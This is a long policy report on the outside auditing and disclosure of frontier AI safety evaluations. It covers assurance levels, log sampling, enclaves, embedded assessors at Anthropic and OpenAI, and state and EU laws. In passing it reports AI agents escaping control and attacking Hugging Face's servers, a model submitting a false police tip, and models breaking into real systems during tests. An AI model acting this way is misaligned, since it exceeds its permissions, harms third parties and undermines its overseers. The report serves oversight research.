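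What someone can check depends mostly on their access. The table compares a member of the public, an evaluator working under an ordinary contract, an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator with access similar to that of company staff) and an authority with legal powers, such as the European Commission.

| Claim | Member of the public | Contracted evaluator | Embedded assessor | Authority with legal powers |
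|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Can use the released model, but has nothing to compare it with | Can compare how the two models answer | Can look up which version went on sale, if the agreement covers release records | Can demand the records and access to the model |
| The company ran the test properly | Can rerun published tests on the public version | Can run its own tests and criticise the company's methods | Can also read transcripts and talk to staff | Can run its own tests and demand the company's working papers |
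| The company reported every relevant result | Can't check | Knows only its own results | Can sample the records it may see | Can demand all the records and punish false answers |
| The finding still holds | May notice that the model behaves differently | Can retest while its access lasts | Can follow changes until the placement ends | Can ask again at any time |

The last column lists formal powers. To use them, an authority also needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one, and Brundage and colleagues say most governments struggle to recruit and keep such people. That is one reason they want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under public supervision.

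### Checking the model and the method

In response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The launch candidates matter more because early checkpoints can differ from them in ability, but customers cannot confirm OpenAI's answer.

Someone with access to the files of both the tested model and the model on the company's servers could quite easily confirm that they are the same. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash. If an evaluator recorded the hash of the model it tested, an inspector could later calculate the hash of the model on the servers and check whether the two match. An evaluator without access to the files can look for statistical patterns in the two models' answers, but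 this is less conclusive.

Even if the weights match, the product may still differ from the one that was tested. The company can change the hidden instructions the model receives, loosen a filter, or give the model a new tool. It can also send some customers' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that seemingly modest changes can make a model much easier to misuse.

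Whether a company ran a test properly is more a matter of expert judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models to assess the risks from AI automating its research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Most readers would not have known how little the survey could show, so an outside expert was useful even without finding a false statement.

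Nobody yet knows how to test properly for some dangers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An embedded assessor could watch a company run such a test exactly as described and still be unable to say whether a good score means the model is safe. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either.

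### Looking for missing results

Suppose a company runs 40 tests on a model, publishes 35 results and withholds five bad ones. An evaluator who reruns the 35 published tests will find that every score is right but will learn nothing about the other five.

Now suppose the company keeps a complete log of its tests and lets the evaluator pick 10 entries at random to compare with what it published. For the evaluator to miss all five withheld results, every one of them must fall among the 30 entries that nobody reads. The chance that at least one is in the sample is therefore

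1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36) ≈ 0.78.

So an evaluator who reads a quarter of the log has about a 78% chance of catching the company. Reading 18 entries would raise that to 96%. The length of the log matters little. If the company had run 4,000 tests and withheld 500, reading ten random entries would still give about a 74% chance. Sampling is therefore practical even when a company runs far more tests than anyone could read about.

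Sampling is much worse at finding a single withheld result. A sample of ten entries out of 40 would include it only 25% of the time, and it might be the most alarming result. The evaluator also has to recognise what an entry means, because one labelled "debugging run" could be a failed safety test.

If the company deletes the five entries before handing over the log, the evaluator has no chance of finding one, even by reading every line. A tamper-evident log makes deletion harder. Each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it, and the company regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider. Removing or altering an old entry later breaks the chain of hashes. But this protects only what the company wrote down, so a company that expects a bad result can leave the test out of the log.

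An evaluator needs a separate record to compare with the log to find tests that were left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking what a company uses its chips for. If each test takes 100 chip-hours, five missing tests would leave 500 chip-hours unexplained. At a company that uses a million chip-hours a week, that is 0.05% of that week's total and could easily get lost among failed jobs and rounding errors. Compute accounting is better suited to finding a large hidden training run than a few hidden evaluations with unfavorable results.

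Employees may be a better source of information about unreported tests, since some of them would have run those tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and paying them bounties. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

### How long a finding lasts

An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company updates the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover the model's everyday behaviour.

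Current practice is a long way from this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but came out on 5 November, 113 days later. The delay doesn't invalidate the finding about July, but readers interested in the models Anthropic was using in November would have needed other evidence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

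A reader of an audit report needs to know which of these problems the auditor could have caught. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make that clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues admit that their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can catch | Estimated cost |
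|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews, for months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
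| 3, high | All models, decisions and relevant staff, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware inspections and surprise visits, continuously | That no one has invented a completely new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

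In the example of the 40 tests, a level 1 auditor would probably see only the 35 published results. A level 2 auditor samples the logs, and so has a good chance of finding the withheld results if the company hasn't edited the logs. Auditors seriously try to catch a company that has edited its logs only at levels 3 and 4.

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible, mainly because auditors lacked tools. Level 3 needs continuous monitoring and computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin, and reliable compute accounting is technically hard. Level 4 also requires evidence that nobody has tampered with the chips, which may mean taking some apart. Money was a smaller obstacle, since $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for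 a company that earns $10 billion.

The institutions needed for levels 3 and 4 didn't exist either. At level 3, someone other than the audited company pays the auditors, and an oversight body can inspect their work. At level 4, several unrelated teams check the same claims independently. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They had in mind uses as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would assume the other might cheat.

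### What enclaves and proofs can establish

Some of the missing tools would let a company prove a test result without handing over its model. One would use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner can't read. The evaluator encrypts its questions and the company encrypts its model. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and releases the score with a signed statement of which program and files it used. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them.

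OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the chips' secure mode slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by close to zero for the larger models tested, so the slowdown probably isn't what limited the trials. A bigger difficulty is that a frontier model runs on many chips at once, and the evaluator has to trust all of them and the company that made them.

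A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model, then proves that the model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

These proofs take much longer to produce than the answers themselves. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, though the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions one after another would take about ten days. Frontier models are larger, and a test that simulates an attack on a corporate network can use up to 100 million tokens. For now, such proofs are more realistic for a short test on a small model than for the evaluations that governments care about most.

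Faster proofs would not stop a company from withholding bad results. Both methods start from a run that the company chose to submit, so a company with 40 results could attach a valid proof to each of the 35 good ones and withhold the other five. It could close much of this gap by giving an outsider a list of its planned tests before it starts, because the outsider could then see which proofs were missing. But the company could still try the tests privately before writing the list and leave out any that went badly.

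### METR's work inside Anthropic

In 2026, evaluators began to get access that made some of these checks possible. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

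Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't stop METR from publishing a report. Like Brundage and colleagues, the company argues that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish.

METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic had become at improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

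This work also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

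Anthropic's public statement was arguably true. It matched the company's central estimate, which, according to the private report, was more likely too high than too low. But the statement understated the acceleration by leaving out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about, and nobody could have discovered this from public documents. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

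Readers then ran into a similar problem with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, particularly in a report about how to make AI progress faster, but withholding this information is also in Anthropic's commercial interest.

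METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't have another expert review the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

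Redactions don't always matter this much. Sato, who answered questions online about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed the cuts, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None affected the conclusions. Evaluators sometimes check whether omissions are justified, but not always. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the cuts were justified. Anthropic's February report on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

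### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The most detailed public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and review selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

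Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like", but it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives or to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

The agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is a large gap. According to California's lawsuit, the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. There may be good security reasons to keep the details private, but OpenAI could let assessors publish only their conclusion.

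Apollo Research's placement is longer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

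NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with voluntarily choosing good partners but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

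OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually give companies time to repair a flaw, because announcing it immediately would help attackers. Delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a company exaggerated its safety, since attackers gain little from learning that and customers may be relying on the claim.

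### Who may call themselves an auditor

The White House Accord commits its six signatories to hiring an outside auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only a narrow set of risks, and then issues a favourable report.

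Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain from a rule that required them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary connected with another auditing firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who do worse work. The firms' financial interest doesn't weaken their criticism of the Accord, because anyone can confirm the omission by reading it. That interest is a better reason for caution about the remedy, because a strict accreditation rule might exclude small research groups that understand frontier models better than a large auditing firm does.

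Existing standards serve different purposes. Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. The American accountants' institute and the company AIUC jointly offer a service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The Accord doesn't require companies to use either.

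Anthropic has published criteria for its evaluators, who need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These are sensible requirements, but it's awkward for a company to set the standard for its own examiners. Brundage and colleagues instead propose an accreditation programme and a public body to supervise AI auditors, like the one that inspects financial auditors. They would also make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Several of the paper's co-authors also have some interest in the proposal, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

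Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, solves only part of the problem. Evaluators still depend on the company's goodwill for access, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. There is some evidence against this fear, at least at Anthropic. METR criticised the company's February risk report in May, and by August METR staff were working inside the company with much deeper access.

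### Whether contracts are enough

The 2026 trials are good evidence for the view that contracts can substitute for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access that no statute required. The evaluators negotiated rights that a legislature might not have thought of, such as the right to disclose how redactions affected their conclusions, and one of them used its access to correct the impression left by a company's public report. The terms are also easy to change, as with CAISI's agreements.

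The company consents to testing for a limited time and can decline to renew. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the details of the follow-up aren't final. If the first report is damaging, OpenAI could offer less access next time without breaking any agreement. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave.

A company that negotiates the scope of an assessment can also keep it away from the most worrying areas, even unintentionally. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour, and a good report on them would not show whether thieves could copy the models' weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about the system examined but misleading about the company. For example, auditors might study a well-protected flagship product and miss a riskier internal model.

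A purely contractual system has the most difficulty with companies that never sign. Outsiders have learned a good deal about Anthropic because it gave METR access, including some things that reflect badly on it. A developer that gives outsiders no access produces no such findings, and may look better as a result. Customers could treat its refusal as a bad sign, but people tend to trust silence too much, and they can learn little from a refusal about which danger to guard against.

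Legal powers can stop companies from refusing a test. An authority can choose which companies to examine, reach models that a company would rather not discuss, and return after a bad report. The law can also make it an offence to falsify a log, which gives staff a strong reason not to delete entries but doesn't make deleted entries easier to find. Private evaluators can still do the testing under a legal mandate. Illinois, for example, will require annual outside audits from 2028 but leave the work to private firms. A similar law could let METR or Transluce keep negotiating the details of an assessment while preventing the company from refusing to have one.

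## What firms can conceal under each regime

Even an assessor the company can't refuse may find little if the company never ran a test or never recorded what its staff noticed. A company can also publish the best of several attempts, narrow what a test covers, delay a report, redact it, limit a model to its own staff, or stay below the size at which a law applies. Most of this is usually legal, and companies often have reasons for it other than concealment, but outsiders miss the same information whatever the reason.

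The table shows ratings for five regimes on each of these gaps, based on each regime's strictest current example. "Open" means the regime does little about the gap, and "narrowed" means it makes withholding information harder or riskier. "Closed" means the company would have to break a specific rule to withhold the information, and the recipient would notice.

| Way of withholding | Public pledge (White House Accord, Seoul) | Confidential voluntary testing (CAISI) | Compulsory public disclosure (California, New York) | Compulsory confidential reporting (EU, and state incident and internal-use reports) | Compulsory audit (Illinois from 2028) |
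|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not running a test | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Not writing a finding down | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Reporting the best of several attempts | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Narrowing the scope | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Delaying | Open | Open | Closed for release reports | Narrowed | Narrowed |
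| Redacting | Open | Open | Narrowed | Closed | Closed towards the auditor |
| Keeping a model internal | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Staying below a legal threshold | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open |

Firms can conceal anything under voluntary pledges because no outsider can require disclosure. Pledges can include deadlines, but the companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced no penalty.

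### Tests not run and findings not written down

CAISI's own tests can make up for some that a company skipped. In California, readers can compare a release report with the company's framework to see whether a promised test is missing, and an Illinois auditor will be able to check for the same omission using internal documents. The EU requires testing outright. None of these measures helps with a test that nobody thought to promise or require.

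Unwritten findings are harder to discover. If an engineer mentions a worrying result in a meeting and nobody records it, neither CAISI nor a reader of the system card will learn of it. The EU reduces this problem by requiring developers to document their red-teaming. An Illinois auditor must assess internal controls, which would normally involve talking to the people who operate them.

Written warnings can stay inside a company too. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the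 models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

OpenAI had published its own account of the attack a month earlier. That account shows that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. In July they ran code on 41 of its production servers. OpenAI replied that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

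OpenAI probably didn't have to report any of the earlier signs. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An email complaining about weak monitoring isn't an incident. SB 53 would have protected the two employees if they had gone to the state's attorney general and held jobs it covers, but it doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper.

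### The best of several attempts

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns users' preferences between models, not safety. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and chose which one's score became public. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

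Choosing the highest score exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Each score equals the model's true level plus a random error, and the typical size of that error is the standard error. Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one variant's error is below *x* standard errors. The chance that all 27 are below *x* is then

Φ(*x*)^27.

This equals one half when *x* is about 1.95, so the median of the largest error is about 1.95 standard errors. The mean is slightly higher, about 2.0, so the top score among 27 identical models is on average about two standard errors too high.

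Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would have gained a little over 20 points by chance.

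LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the copies to ordinary noise. It puts the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new users vote. The two estimates are compatible if the Cohere copies received far fewer votes, because the standard error falls with the square root of the vote count. LMArena also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper does give inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

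An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that variants often differ in quality and that part of a benchmark's job is to help a company find its best variant. This is a good defence of private testing but a weaker defence of keeping the other scores secret. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address this secrecy, since companies could still pick the winner and quietly withdraw the rest (Willison's blog).

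Meta's published score also came from a different model than the one it released. In a statement quoted on the blog Birchtree, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta told The Verge at the time that it experiments with all types of custom variants.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a safeguard that each block 90% of attacks, and tests each version on 200 randomly chosen attacks. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the best version will appear to block about 94%. Testing that version again on new attacks would remove the exaggeration. LMArena promised something similar. If a company tested more than 10 variants at once, the winner's score would stay "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Readers of a system card that reports only the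 94% would have no reason to ask for a second test.

CAISI knows how many attempts its own testers made, but not how many versions the company tried first. Under SB 53, presenting the best score as typical might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An auditor or the European Commission could count the attempts in the company's records, if the company kept a record of every attempt.

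### Narrow tests and late reports

A company that tests only for risks it expects to handle well can publish every result and still mislead. SB 53 limits this by defining catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A company's framework must address these risks, but the company can still choose an easy test for each. Signatories of the EU's code must also assess a fixed list of risks, including harmful manipulation of people. The Illinois auditor will check the company against the company's own framework. Under CAISI's agreements, the company decides which model and version to hand over.

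Deadlines work best when they are tied to a public event. A large developer in California can't release a new frontier model and postpone its report without the public noticing. Deadlines work less well for incidents because the company is usually the first to learn of them, and it may not learn of them at all.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

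Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", although the website had marked the tip as spam and no detective ever received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

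The company took nine days to tell the police once it knew, but most of the delay came from not noticing, which a reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened. A false tip that hurt nobody almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident under California's or New York's law, so neither law's deadline would have applied. If both had applied and New York's act had been in force, nine days would have met California's 15-day limit, which runs from discovery according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but missed New York's 72-hour limit.

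Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. These records contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The episode modestly supports audits, because preparing records for an outsider exposed an incident that the company's own review had missed. However, an annual audit could still leave a problem unreported for many months.

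### What a company may redact

The laws in California and New York have almost the same redaction rules, while the EU's code relies on giving regulators the full text. The table compares them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
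| Must the company explain the redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | Yes, where possible | No |
| Must it keep the full version? | For five years | For five years | For at least ten years |
| Who can see the full version? | No official by right; the attorney general could seek it with a subpoena | Apparently no official by right | The AI Office receives it automatically |

The redactions in California and New York must be "necessary", but nobody routinely checks whether they are. "Public safety" is also a broad ground for redaction. A company could sincerely decide that the public is safer not knowing how often its safeguards fail, and readers who see only a general explanation couldn't judge whether that was reasonable. The duty to keep the full text is still useful because a court or investigator may later read what the company removed, which should discourage the least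 defensible redactions.

Lawmakers in both states considered giving officials more access. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 gave the same right to New York's attorney general and its homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendments appear to have dropped it. Officials could have used it to check redactions without making anything public, so dropping it weakened oversight and protected little that confidentiality rules couldn't.

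Signatories of the EU's code give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, unredacted unless national security laws require otherwise. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. European regulators should therefore see more than California's regulators do, though the European public may see less than California's. An Illinois auditor will also see unredacted documents. In the table of regimes, "closed" for the EU and Illinois means that the company can't hide the text from the regulator or the auditor. The public may still see only an edited version, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic.

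### Unreleased models and models below the threshold

Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them. California requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). Even a highly capable model needs no report of its own while only staff use it.

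Large developers do have some duties for these models. Their public frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state quarterly risk summaries. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Incident reports in California must indicate whether the incident involved internal use.

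Neither state appears to require companies to list the models their staff use, so an official who receives a summary about one model may not know that the company has a stronger one. The auditor in Illinois could find out, because checking compliance with a framework that covers internal use means asking which models the framework applies to.

The EU's incident-reporting rules may leave a larger gap. Constantin reports that they may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The rules apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and a research model used only in an American laboratory may never qualify. If so, companies would have to report an attack by a released model but might not have to report the same attack by an unreleased one.

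Thresholds exempt some models completely. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit in the three states, doesn't have to report on it under their frontier laws, even if the model is dangerous. A developer can fall below the limit without trying to avoid the law, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. *California SB 53* (2025) concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The EU exempts fewer models because its threshold is lower and it can designate individual models below it.

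### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy protects people outside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the Anthropic report that disclosed the false police tip, omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities. In some cases Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and naming the server's owner would have shown attackers where to look. But readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal. Anthropic notified the affected government agencies and briefed the White House on those cases, so at least some people outside the company could question that judgement.

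Companies also have good reason to withhold dangerous methods. If an evaluation shows that a model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, readers of a full report would learn which step it was and how to ask the model for help. The company could still publish the conclusion that its safeguards had failed.

Trade secrets are harder to assess because disclosure can do real commercial harm, but companies can also easily claim harm where there is none. A developer's evaluations may include data licensed from other companies under confidentiality agreements. Martinez points out that SB 53's right to redact covers only published documents, so developers also worry about what they send to the state. California exempts incident reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, and federal and other state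 agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. With so many possible recipients, a company could reasonably fear a leak.

Staff also need room to raise half-formed suspicions, argue about them and be wrong. If they expect all their messages to be published, they'll probably make fewer accusations and phrase them more gently. But the reported emails at OpenAI show the limits of this argument, because the employees were candid in private and, according to them, the executives did nothing.

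All four reasons support keeping some details from the public. They are much weaker reasons to keep those details from a regulator that can keep them confidential, and weaker still as reasons to hide a test's overall result.

### How a legal duty can leave less on paper

Disclosure laws can also discourage companies from producing information they would have to disclose. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of internal-use risk, so a company that finishes fewer formal assessments has less to summarise. More importantly, once investigators can obtain internal documents, a written warning can become evidence, so a lawyer has reason to suggest that staff discuss a problem by phone before they write it down.

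Suppose a frank memo about a flaw would save a company $300,000 by helping its engineers, but would add $10 million to the damages if it came out in a lawsuit. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected cost is $100,000, and the company gains by having someone write the memo. If new disclosure duties raise the chance to 5%, the expected cost is $500,000, and a company that cares only about money would prefer that nobody wrote it. Without the memo, the engineers are less likely to understand the flaw and an auditor is less likely to find it.

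Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after data breaches, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing reports or recommendations, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain them. This makes it harder for companies to learn from the breach. AI developers face similar incentives, particularly now that OpenAI faces legal action over the attack on Hugging Face.

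Companies also have reasons to keep more records. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to show with detailed test records. Large teams also can't build a frontier model without writing a great deal down. Lawmakers can strengthen these incentives by requiring specific records, as the EU does for red-teaming, so that a missing record is itself a violation. This should work fairly well for planned tests. It would help much less with engineers' suspicions, which no rule requires anyone to record, and auditors would have to rely on interviews to learn about them.

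## How company accounts became compulsory and audited

Company accounts once had many of the gaps that AI safety reports have now. In the 1920s an American company with thousands of shareholders could often keep its sales secret, or publish accounts that no outsider had checked. Congress closed some of these gaps in 1933 and 1934, extended the rules to more companies in 1964, and put auditors under public inspection in 2002. Economists still disagree about how much the 1933 and 1934 laws achieved.

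### What companies published before 1933

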